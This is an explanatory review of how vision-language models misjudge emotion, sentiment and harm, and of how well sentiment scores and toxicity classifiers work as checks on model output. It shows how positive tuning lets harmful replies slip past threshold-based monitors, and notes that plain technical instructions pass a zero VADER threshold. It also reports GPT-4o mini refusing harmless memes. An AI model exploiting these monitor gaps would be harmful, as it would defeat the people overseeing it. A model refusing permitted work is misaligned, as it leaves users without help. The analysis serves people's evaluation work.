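Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, tested a wider range of images, from ordinary photographs to abstract paintings. They asked seven models which emotion an image would evoke, using 9,009 images from five datasets (EmoSet, FI, Emotion6, ArtPhoto and Abstract). Five of the models were from the LLaVA and LLaVA-Next families, and the others were Qwen-VL and GPT-4o.

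The study defines a model's positive bias as the probability that it assigns a positive emotion to a negative image:

$$p_p = P(c \in S_P \mid l \in S_N)$$

Here $l$ is the dataset's label, $c$ is the model's choice, and $S_P$ and $S_N$ are the sets of positive and negative emotions. If a model chooses a positive emotion for 30 of 100 negative images, its positive bias is 0.3. Negative bias is the share of positive images for which the model chooses a negative emotion. A model that guessed at random among four positive and four negative emotions would score 0.5 on both, so a model leans positive only if its positive bias is larger than its negative bias.

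For most of these models, the bias depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. All the models leaned positive when the prompt listed the possible emotions, but all except GPT-4o leaned negative when they could answer with any word. Bhattacharyya and Wang matched each free answer to the listed emotion closest in meaning, which might have caused some of the reversal. Grouping the listed emotions by sentiment instead of ordering them alphabetically generally increased the positive bias of every model except GPT-4o, whichever group came first.

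GPT-4o's positive lean is more stable than the other models', which could be an effect of the preference tuning OpenAI used on it. However, GPT-4o differs from the other models in too many ways for the comparison to show that the tuning is the cause.

The models also recognized some negative emotions more often than others. LLaVA-Next recognized 64% of the images labelled disgust but only 3% of those labelled anger. Models could mistake anger for another negative emotion, which wouldn't be positive bias.

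The choice of images may have exaggerated the bias. For EmoSet and FI, the researchers kept only images that a specially trained classifier had labelled wrongly or with less confidence. It had labelled some negative images with bright colours, toys or children as amusing. Such images probably lead models to err on the positive side more often than ordinary photographs do. Still, most of the mistakes seem to be real. The researchers had people review about 500 errors, and where a model had confused positive and negative emotions, they agreed with the dataset's label more often than with the model's.

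Studies from 2026 don't find a consistent positive tilt. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which compares emotional responses across cultures, found that models chose surprise and amusement too often for images, and contentment and embarrassment too rarely. Amusement and contentment are both pleasant, so these models seem to overuse striking emotions rather than pleasant ones in general.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose at random between equivalent options, and repeated each question 50 times. The models often strongly favoured one option, but on emotional items they didn't all lean in the same direction. A strong shared attraction to happy images should have shown up in this test, although it didn't measure whether models recognize emotions.

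Other models lean towards neutral, as the tuned models' summaries did. In *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed 7,442 clips of actors expressing one of six emotions to Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n. The models' most common wrong answer was "neutral". When the researchers removed that option, Qwen2.5-Omni's most common wrong answer for clips with the actors' faces visible became "happy", although the other four options were all negative. Qwen2.5-Omni may therefore have a positive tilt that its neutral answers had hidden. Gemma 3n's wrong answers followed a different pattern once "neutral" was removed.

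### Describing an image, then scoring the description

Some researchers judge an image's sentiment in two stages. A vision-language model describes the image, then a second model rates how positive or negative the description is, without access to the image.

Da Silva and colleagues tested this method on PerceptSent, a collection of 5,000 mostly outdoor photographs with ratings from five people for each. The best combination used GPT-4o mini to describe the images and ModernBERT, a text model, to score the descriptions. The table compares its F1 scores, as percentages, with those of GPT-4o mini when it classified the images directly:

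| Categories | Raters who agreed | Direct | Two stages | Two stages, scorer fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | at least 3 of 5 | 61.2 | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| 3 | all 5 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 95.8 |
| 5 | at least 3 of 5 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 58.4 |
| 5 | all 5 | 75.8 | 72.2 | 84.4 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning ModernBERT on descriptions of images with known ratings. The fine-tuned model may have learned how GPT-4o mini usually words its descriptions, so that it no longer counted a routine "calm" as praise.

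The method also worked on DeepSent, a set of 1,269 images from Twitter, without further training. On images where at least three of five raters agreed, it was 88.0% accurate, compared with 81.5% for the best earlier method. On images where all five agreed, it was 95.6% accurate, compared with 88.3%.

However, the scorer can't recover what a description leaves out. One PerceptSent photograph shows an untidy street with a pile of rubbish on the left. Raters mentioned trash, pollution and a lack of maintenance, and the correct label was negative. None of the descriptions from the study's three vision-language models mentioned the rubbish. They instead included parked cars, a few pedestrians and a calm atmosphere. Every combination of a vision-language model and a fine-tuned scorer got the label wrong, probably because the descriptions made the scene seem neutral.

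In the DeepSent test, a mistake like this could have led the scorer to label a negative image as positive, because the researchers had trained it to group neutral images with positive ones. The missing information also limits how well any scorer can do. If the descriptions omit the harm in 20% of harmful images, even a perfect scorer can find only 80% of them, unless it also flags descriptions that sound harmless.

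The models may have left out the rubbish because they failed to detect it, rather than because they were biased towards pleasant descriptions. GPT-4o mini did mention rubbish in another photograph, describing overflowing bins as a sign of neglect. In a third, it described a person sitting on the ground who seemed to be asking for help, while MiniGPT-4 described a sunny street and someone carrying a skateboard.

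Descriptions can also make the scores too negative. The method rated a picture of a steam train as negative, perhaps because the description mentioned thick steam billowing from a smokestack.

### Recognizing harm in words but not in images

A vision-language model can also recognize what an unsafe image shows and still classify it as safe. In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Qu and colleagues collected 1,567 images of 75 unsafe concepts, such as self-harm, sexual harassment and hate symbols. They asked eight models a multiple-choice question about what each image showed, then asked whether the image was safe or appropriate in general settings such as social media. For comparison, they repeated the safety question with a blank image and named the concept in words, as in "If an image shows cyberbullying".

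| Model | Identified the concept | Judged the image unsafe | Judged the named concept unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 53% | 36% | 81% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 45% | 52% | 85% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 61% | 14% | 79% |
| LLaVA-7B | 93% | 37% | 95% |
| LLaVA-13B | 95% | 58% | 95% |
| InternLM | 95% | 42% | 93% |
| CogVLM | 90% | 43% | 91% |
| GPT-4V | 97% | 70% | 92% |

The first column leaves out the one-third of responses in which a model refused or didn't choose an option. Even so, the other two columns differ greatly for every model.

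One picture of cyberbullying included the words "You Loser". LLaVA-7B ignored the words, described a person using a laptop and approved the image for online forums. Qu and colleagues suggest that models focus on common objects and were trained on few unsafe images. The language models inside these systems could already recognize harm in text, so leniency in the language models is unlikely to explain the gap.

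The text scores may exaggerate how well the models understood harm, though, because all 75 concepts were unsafe and a model could score well by rejecting any prompt with an alarming word. The researchers also tried acceptable contexts, such as showing a Confederate flag in a historical documentary about extremism. LLaVA-7B approved only 6.5% of the named concepts in such contexts. It approved 26% of the images in these contexts, although it had judged about 63% of them safe when the prompt gave no specific context. Words such as "extremist" in the prompt may have influenced its answers more than the image did.

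To close the gap, Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B with reinforcement learning. A classifier read each reply and gave a higher reward if the reply correctly judged the image safe or unsafe. The researchers also added a bonus for length, to encourage explanations, and the usual KL penalty. They call this simplified RLHF, but the reward came from known labels and not from people's preferences. They compared the result with supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

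| Training | Unsafe images judged correctly | Safe images judged correctly | General ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 96% | 0.71 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 98% | 0.56 |
| DPO | 31% | 98% | 0.66 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88% | 92% | 0.69 |

The model trained with supervised fine-tuning recognized the most unsafe images, but its replies followed a fixed template and explained little. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its general ability and gave more informative answers.

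Preference tuning with DPO made LLaVA-7B worse at recognizing harmful images. After tuning, it described a Confederate flag as "a symbol of patriotism and national pride". This before-and-after test covers only one vision-language model and measures judgements of safety, not sentiment. The preferred replies stated the correct label, so the training data didn't reward calling harmful images safe, and the reason for the drop is unclear.

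The gains from reinforcement learning were smaller on unfamiliar material. On a separate collection of morally positive and negative images, accuracy rose from 67% to 72%.

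## Sentiment scores as a check for harmful content

Qu and colleagues asked vision-language models directly whether an image was harmful. It takes fewer resources to score the tone of a model's reply and treat a low score as a warning. Some developers flag individual replies this way, and researchers compare scores for different groups of people to look for bias.

Both uses rely on harmful text sounding negative, but much of it doesn't, and training that makes a model more positive could cause these checks to miss more of it. No published study appears to have measured how well a sentiment-based check works on the same model before and after RLHF. A simple calculation can still show how much a more positive tone might affect the check, and when a developer could correct for it.

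### Flagging low scores

Protect AI's *Sentiment Scanner* describes a check of this kind in a toolkit for filtering language models' output. The scanner runs NLTK's version of VADER on each reply and flags any that score below a threshold the developer chooses. The documentation's example uses 0. Scoring a short text takes about 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary cloud server, so a developer can easily check every reply.

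The documentation says the scanner is meant to keep interactions constructive and positive, and the toolkit has a separate scanner for toxic language. WhyLabs' *LLM Monitoring Features*, a guide to software for monitoring language models, links sentiment more closely to harm by recommending sentiment and toxicity classifiers to detect content that may be harmful or inappropriate. It also advises customer-service companies to maintain a positive sentiment. A company that followed both suggestions might train its assistant to sound pleasant and so raise the sentiment score it uses to detect harm.

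A threshold of 0 also lets through any text with none of VADER's rated words, because that text scores exactly 0. Instructions for making a weapon could pass if they were written in plain technical language.

### Comparing groups of people

To test for bias, researchers give a model prompts that mention or show different kinds of people, then compare the sentiment of its responses. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) did this for occupations, countries, races and religions. Average sentiment scores were notably lower for some groups than for others.

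*BOLD* (2021) compared groups on sentiment, toxicity and regard, a measure of how a text portrays people. Sentiment was negative in 8.2% of texts about African Americans, compared with 7.5% for European Americans, 7.0% for Hispanic and Latino Americans and 4.9% for Asian Americans. The other two measures also showed a bias against African Americans, so in this case the sentiment gap seems to have reflected a real problem.

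Vision-language models allow a more controlled comparison, because researchers can change the person in a picture and keep the rest nearly the same. Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024) used synthetic images made this way to study how to reduce bias in these models without retraining them. One set might show a doctor whose race and gender change from image to image. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 to describe each image or list keywords for the person's characteristics, and counted a response as negative if its VADER score was −0.05 or lower.

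They then tried to make the models mention race, age, gender and body type less often. Their main method, PAR, finds a pattern of internal activity associated with such mentions and removes it while the model writes. A variant, PARzero, finds the pattern from the image itself and needs no extra data. The table shows the gap between the racial groups with the most and the fewest negative responses:

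| Method | LLaVA-1.5, gap per 1,000 responses | Llama 3.2, gap per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 41 |
| PAR | 14 | 29 |
| PARzero | 11 | 49 |

PAR narrowed the gap in both models, while PARzero narrowed it in one and widened it in the other. But the figures don't show what the negative responses contained. A model might describe someone's expression as sad in one picture and insult the person in another, and both responses would count equally.

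A model's training text can also change a gap. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared completions from models trained on different collections of text with Wikipedia passages about the same groups. Models trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, tended to be more positive about every ethnic group. Most models also became more positive about both men and women, but often more so about women, so a positive shift can create a gap as well as close one.

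### When tone and harm come apart

A letter might advise a landlord to turn away tenants of a particular religion, then thank him for his kindness and wish him every success. The advice is harmful, but most of the emotional words are pleasant. The letter would probably get a high sentiment score because the score measures the wording, not the advice.

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019) introduced a measure called regard to address part of this problem. Sentiment measures how positive a text is overall, whereas regard measures how it makes a particular group look. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) gives an example from the original dataset, in which someone "was a pimp and her friend was happy". The first half has negative regard, but the second half has positive sentiment. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), sentiment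 tools often rate "The man worked as a pimp" as neutral, although the occupation carries a stigma.

Hostility can also depend on something outside the text. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (Selvanayagam and Kurti, 2025) cites the phrase "love the way you smell today", which becomes hateful when paired with a picture of a skunk. If "love" is the only word VADER rates, the phrase scores about 0.64, as high as the customer's remark about falling in love with a product.

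Sentiment scores can also wrongly flag harmless text as harmful because its subject is grim. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) discusses a news item about vandals targeting the home of Black women in Maryland. The item reports a hostile act without expressing hostility. An accurate summary of it would need some unpleasant words, as would an explanation of a disease's symptoms or an answer to a question about a war.

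*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) shows that VADER responds strongly to subject matter. Some of its 480 short passages convey emotions without naming them, and others are neutral. VADER distinguished the emotional passages from the neutral ones, but none of the 441 strongly rated words it found were names of emotions. It picked up "death" and "died" in stories about medical failures, and "withdrawal" and "violations" in stories about financial betrayal. VADER could give a lower score to a reply about withdrawing money from a bank for the same reason.

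VADER also can't reliably tell whether a writer endorses, rejects or reports a claim, as *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) points out. A reply that quotes an insult to explain why it is offensive could therefore score as low as the insult.

To partly correct for grim subjects in bias tests, *Dialect vs Demographics* subtracts the negative regard in a Wikipedia passage on the same subject from the negative regard in a model's text. A developer could do something similar with sentiment when a model summarizes a source, but most replies to users have no source to compare with.

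### A worked example

Suppose a developer flags every reply that scores below −0.05. Harmful replies have an average score of −0.1 and harmless ones average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group. These numbers are invented. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the share that falls below the threshold is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $t$ is the threshold, $\mu$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The function $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For harmful replies the value is $(-0.05+0.1)/0.4 = 0.125$, so the check catches about 55% of them. For harmless replies it is $(-0.05-0.3)/0.4 = -0.875$, so the check wrongly flags about 19%.

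Now suppose that tuning makes the model more positive. The table shows what happens if both averages rise by 0.3, and what happens if only the average for harmful replies does:

| Situation | Threshold | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | −0.05 | 55% | 19% |
| Both averages rise | −0.05 | 27% | 5% |
| Both averages rise | 0.25 | 55% | 19% |
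| Only harmful replies rise | −0.05 | 27% | 19% |
| Only harmful replies rise | 0.25 | 55% | 45% |

When the average scores of harmful and harmless replies rise by the same amount, raising the threshold by that amount restores the original results. But a developer who didn't notice the shift could easily think the model had become safer. Suppose 100 out of every 10,000 replies are harmful, both before and after tuning. Before tuning, the check flags about 1,940 replies, and 55 of them are harmful. Afterwards it flags about 540, and 27 are harmful. A larger share of the flags are now correct (about 5% instead of 3%), but the check misses 73 harmful replies instead of 45.

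When only the harmful replies become more positive, changing the threshold can't restore the original results. The best the check can do depends on the distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations:

$$\text{share caught} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(f) + d\big), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $f$ is the share of harmless replies that the developer is willing to flag by mistake, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. Before tuning, $d$ is 1, and it falls to 0.25 if only the harmful replies' scores rise. If the developer accepts flagging 19% of harmless replies, the check then catches only 27% of harmful ones. The chance that a randomly chosen harmful reply scores lower than a randomly chosen harmless one falls from 76% to 57%, and 50% would mean the scores were useless.

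VADER's word values show how either kind of change could happen. A reply whose values add up to −1.9 scores −0.44, and one whose values add up to 1.9 scores 0.44. If the tuned model adds "great" to both, their scores rise to 0.30 and 0.79. They are still in the same order, so a new threshold can separate them. If the model adds "great" only to the negative reply, to soften it, the gap between the scores shrinks from 0.88 to 0.14.

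A narrower range of sentiment scores doesn't necessarily make the check worse. If tuning halved every score, the averages would move closer together, but each group's spread would also halve. $d$ would still be 1, and a threshold of −0.025 would give the original results. The check loses information only if the groups overlap more after tuning. The study of neutral summaries didn't label any of them as harmful, so its results can't show whether the overlap increased.

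A more positive tone can also distort comparisons between groups of people. Suppose responses about one group average 0.3 and responses about another average 0.2, again with a standard deviation of 0.4. If scores below −0.05 count as negative, the model writes about 75 more negative responses per 1,000 about the second group. If both averages rise by 0.3, that gap falls to about 32 per 1,000, although the averages still differ by 0.1. The bias would appear to have more than halved by the measure that Ratzlaff and colleagues used. But it would have grown as a ratio, because negative responses would be 1.6 times as common for the second group, up from 1.4 times.

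The normal distribution is only an approximation. VADER scores can't exceed 1, but in the example about 16% of harmless replies would score above 1 after the shift. Real harmful replies also vary in tone, so some would score very low while others would sound friendly. A developer would need to measure catch rates on replies that people had labelled.

### Scores before and after tuning

Meta published one of the closest comparisons with *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the model whose book reviews became so positive. Meta gave the base and chat versions the beginnings of sentences about 18 groups of professions, taken from BOLD, and measured sentiment with VADER. The table summarizes the results for two model sizes:

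| Model | Average across professions | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-chat, 13 billion | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2, 34 billion | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-chat, 34 billion | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The scores rose for 15 of the 18 groups in the smaller model and for all 18 in the larger one. In the worked example, a rise of 0.12, like the larger model's, would reduce the share of harmful replies caught from 55% to 43%. In Dunlap and McCoy's study, GPT-4o's imitations scored about 0.12 higher on average than human text. An increase of 0.3 is larger than both differences.

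The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring professions also shrank, from 0.48 to 0.29 in the smaller model and from 0.49 to 0.38 in the larger one. Both chat models therefore look fairer than their base models on a sentiment-based measure of bias. This could be a real improvement, or the chat models might just produce polite text about everyone. Bai and colleagues had the same difficulty telling these explanations apart in 2022, when sentiment rose for every racial and religious group.

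These results don't show how well a sentiment check would work. Meta's chat models had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, and ordinary sentences about professions are a poor substitute for harmful replies. Nobody counted how many harmful replies fell on each side of a score threshold.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured toxicity, rather than sentiment, at each stage of training. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on Anthropic's preference data, and tested each model before this training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after RLHF or DPO. The models continued about 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scored five continuations of each prompt, and the researchers averaged the highest score from each prompt.

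Toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell again after RLHF or DPO, so the overall change was negligible. The models probably learned little about toxicity from the preference data, since the preferred replies had an average toxicity of 0.13 and the rejected ones 0.18. Sentiment rose after Anthropic's own RLHF, which used the same kind of data. A model's tone might therefore become more positive without its worst output becoming less toxic, but no one has measured both in the same models.

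Li and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements about groups of people. Agreement rose from less than 40% before training to more than 80% after, mostly because of supervised fine-tuning. A "yes" to a stereotyped statement contains no hostile words, so a sentiment-based check would probably miss it.

### Classifiers trained to recognize harm

A developer can also use a classifier trained on examples of harmful text. Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner* uses one that estimates the probability that a reply is toxic and by default flags anything above 0.5. Such a classifier could learn to flag dangerous instructions even when they are friendly, so a warmer tone should affect it less than it affects VADER. But a classifier trained mainly on insults might miss harmful advice that sounds polite.

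In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared several classifiers with human judgement. They randomly chose 600 replies from models that had been asked to do ordinary tasks, such as translation or summarization, on harmful material. Two people labelled each reply as harmful or harmless and agreed closely. OpenAI's Moderation API and the second and third versions of Meta's Llama Guard were each about 80% accurate. Perspective and the first Llama Guard were each less than 73% accurate.

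Even the best classifiers therefore misclassified one reply in five. The comparison may have favoured the Moderation API, because the researchers had used it to select the harmful material in the prompts. The accuracy figures don't distinguish missed harm from false alarms.

Chu and colleagues didn't test a sentiment score, so its accuracy on the same replies is unknown. In the worked example, a sentiment score can correctly classify at most about 69% of an even mix of harmful and harmless replies. Reaching 80% would require the average scores for the two kinds of reply to be about 1.7 standard deviations apart instead of 1.

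General-purpose language models can do much better on simpler material. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short sentences designed to test hate speech classifiers. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful sentences) above 95%. But many of HateCheck's sentences are explicit, while the replies in the other study were often translations or summaries of long passages.

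A model with high overall accuracy can still be biased. HateCheck uses many of the same sentences for seven different groups, so Wang and Song could compare statements that differed only in the group mentioned. The model Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points.

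The models' explanations suggest why. For 22 of the 30 sentences about women that Hy4 Preview missed, it treated the hostility as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, even though it had recognized at least one other version of the same sentence as an attack on a protected group. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex didn't close the gap. This kind of test finds errors that a comparison of average sentiment would miss, because people have already established that every version of the sentence is hateful.

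### Tuned models that flag too much

When researchers ask tuned models directly whether something is hateful, the models often label harmless text as hateful. This can be consistent with a positive tone, since training that discourages hostile language could make a model both write more pleasantly and react more strongly to sensitive words in other people's writing.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b chat, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 on three collections of implicit hate speech, which conveys hostility indirectly. They compared precision, the share of flagged statements that were hateful, with recall, the share of hateful statements that the model flagged. Recall divided by precision equals the number of flagged statements divided by the number of hateful ones, so a model with 80% recall and 50% precision flags 1.6 times as many statements as are hateful.

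On one collection, Mixtral's recall was 20 to 50 percentage points higher than its precision, depending on the prompt. Llama 2's recall was up to 33 points higher than its precision when it had to fill in a blank with "hateful" or "neutral", but the two were roughly equal when it also had to explain its answer. GPT-3.5's precision was slightly higher than its recall.

The false alarms mostly involved harmless statements that combined a minority group with a sensitive subject, like the news item about vandals in Maryland. They were much less common in a collection whose harmless statements rarely contained both. The researchers didn't test the models before tuning, so the study can't show that tuning made them oversensitive.

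Two studies of memes reached very different results for the same model. Selvanayagam and Kurti showed GPT-4o mini about 500 memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge, a collection of memes whose meaning often depends on both the picture and the words. The model correctly flagged 113 of 125 hateful memes but also flagged 104 harmless ones, so nearly half of its flags were wrong.

GPT-4o mini also refused to analyse 144 memes. The paper says that its table of results excludes these refusals, but the numbers in the table add up to 487, the total with refusals included. The false-alarm rate is therefore uncertain. By the printed numbers, the model wrongly flagged 29% of harmless memes, but the rate would be higher if the table counted refusals as memes correctly judged harmless.

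To find out what had caused the refusals, the researchers sent each of the 144 images again without its text. GPT-4o mini refused 72 of them, including a common picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. The researchers attribute the other 72 refusals to the text. But they didn't send the text alone, so in some cases the combination of image and text may have been responsible.

In Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, missed hate was the larger problem. The researchers showed four models 500 memes from the same challenge, half of them hateful. They gave the models either instructions alone or instructions with three labelled examples:

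| Model | Examples in prompt | Hateful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | none | 38% | 34% |
| Qwen2-7B | none | 34% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | three | 46% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | none | 51% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | three | 57% | 26% |

LLaVA-7B flagged hateful memes only slightly more often than harmless ones. GPT-4o mini did best, but it caught only 51% to 57% of hateful memes, compared with 90% in the other study. The studies used different parts of the collection and different prompts. The 2025 prompt had the model analyze the image, the text and how they worked together, which may have led it to find more hidden meanings.

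Chowdhury and colleagues found both false positives and false negatives. LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku called a neutral meme hateful, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". But Claude 3 Haiku failed to flag a picture of a distressed immigrant family captioned "family trip in Mexico", explaining that it showed a family trip without any hateful content. If a developer used this model to describe images and then scored the descriptions, the score would miss the cruelty because the description would leave it out.

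In *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification*, Yang (2024) claims the opposite, that alignment has weakened models' ability to detect slurs. Yang used NV-Embed-v2, a model built from Mistral 7B, to convert social media comments into numerical representations, then trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier matched human labels 94% of the time. When Yang read a sample of the disagreements, the classifier seemed to be right in about 70% of them. It handled long comments better than the human labellers, but it missed some short comments that contained an obvious racial slur.

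To find the cause, Yang asked the Instruct version of Mistral 7B for the most offensive slur against Black people. It replied with the euphemism "N-word", and Yang concluded that self-censorship in Mistral 7B had limited the classifier. However, a model that avoids writing a slur may still recognize one. The Instruct version has also had extra training, so its answers aren't good evidence about the base model. Yang notes that the limitation could also have come from NV-Embed-v2's training, part of which used material with very little toxic text. Training the same classifier on representations from Mistral 7B before and after tuning would better test whether alignment is the cause.
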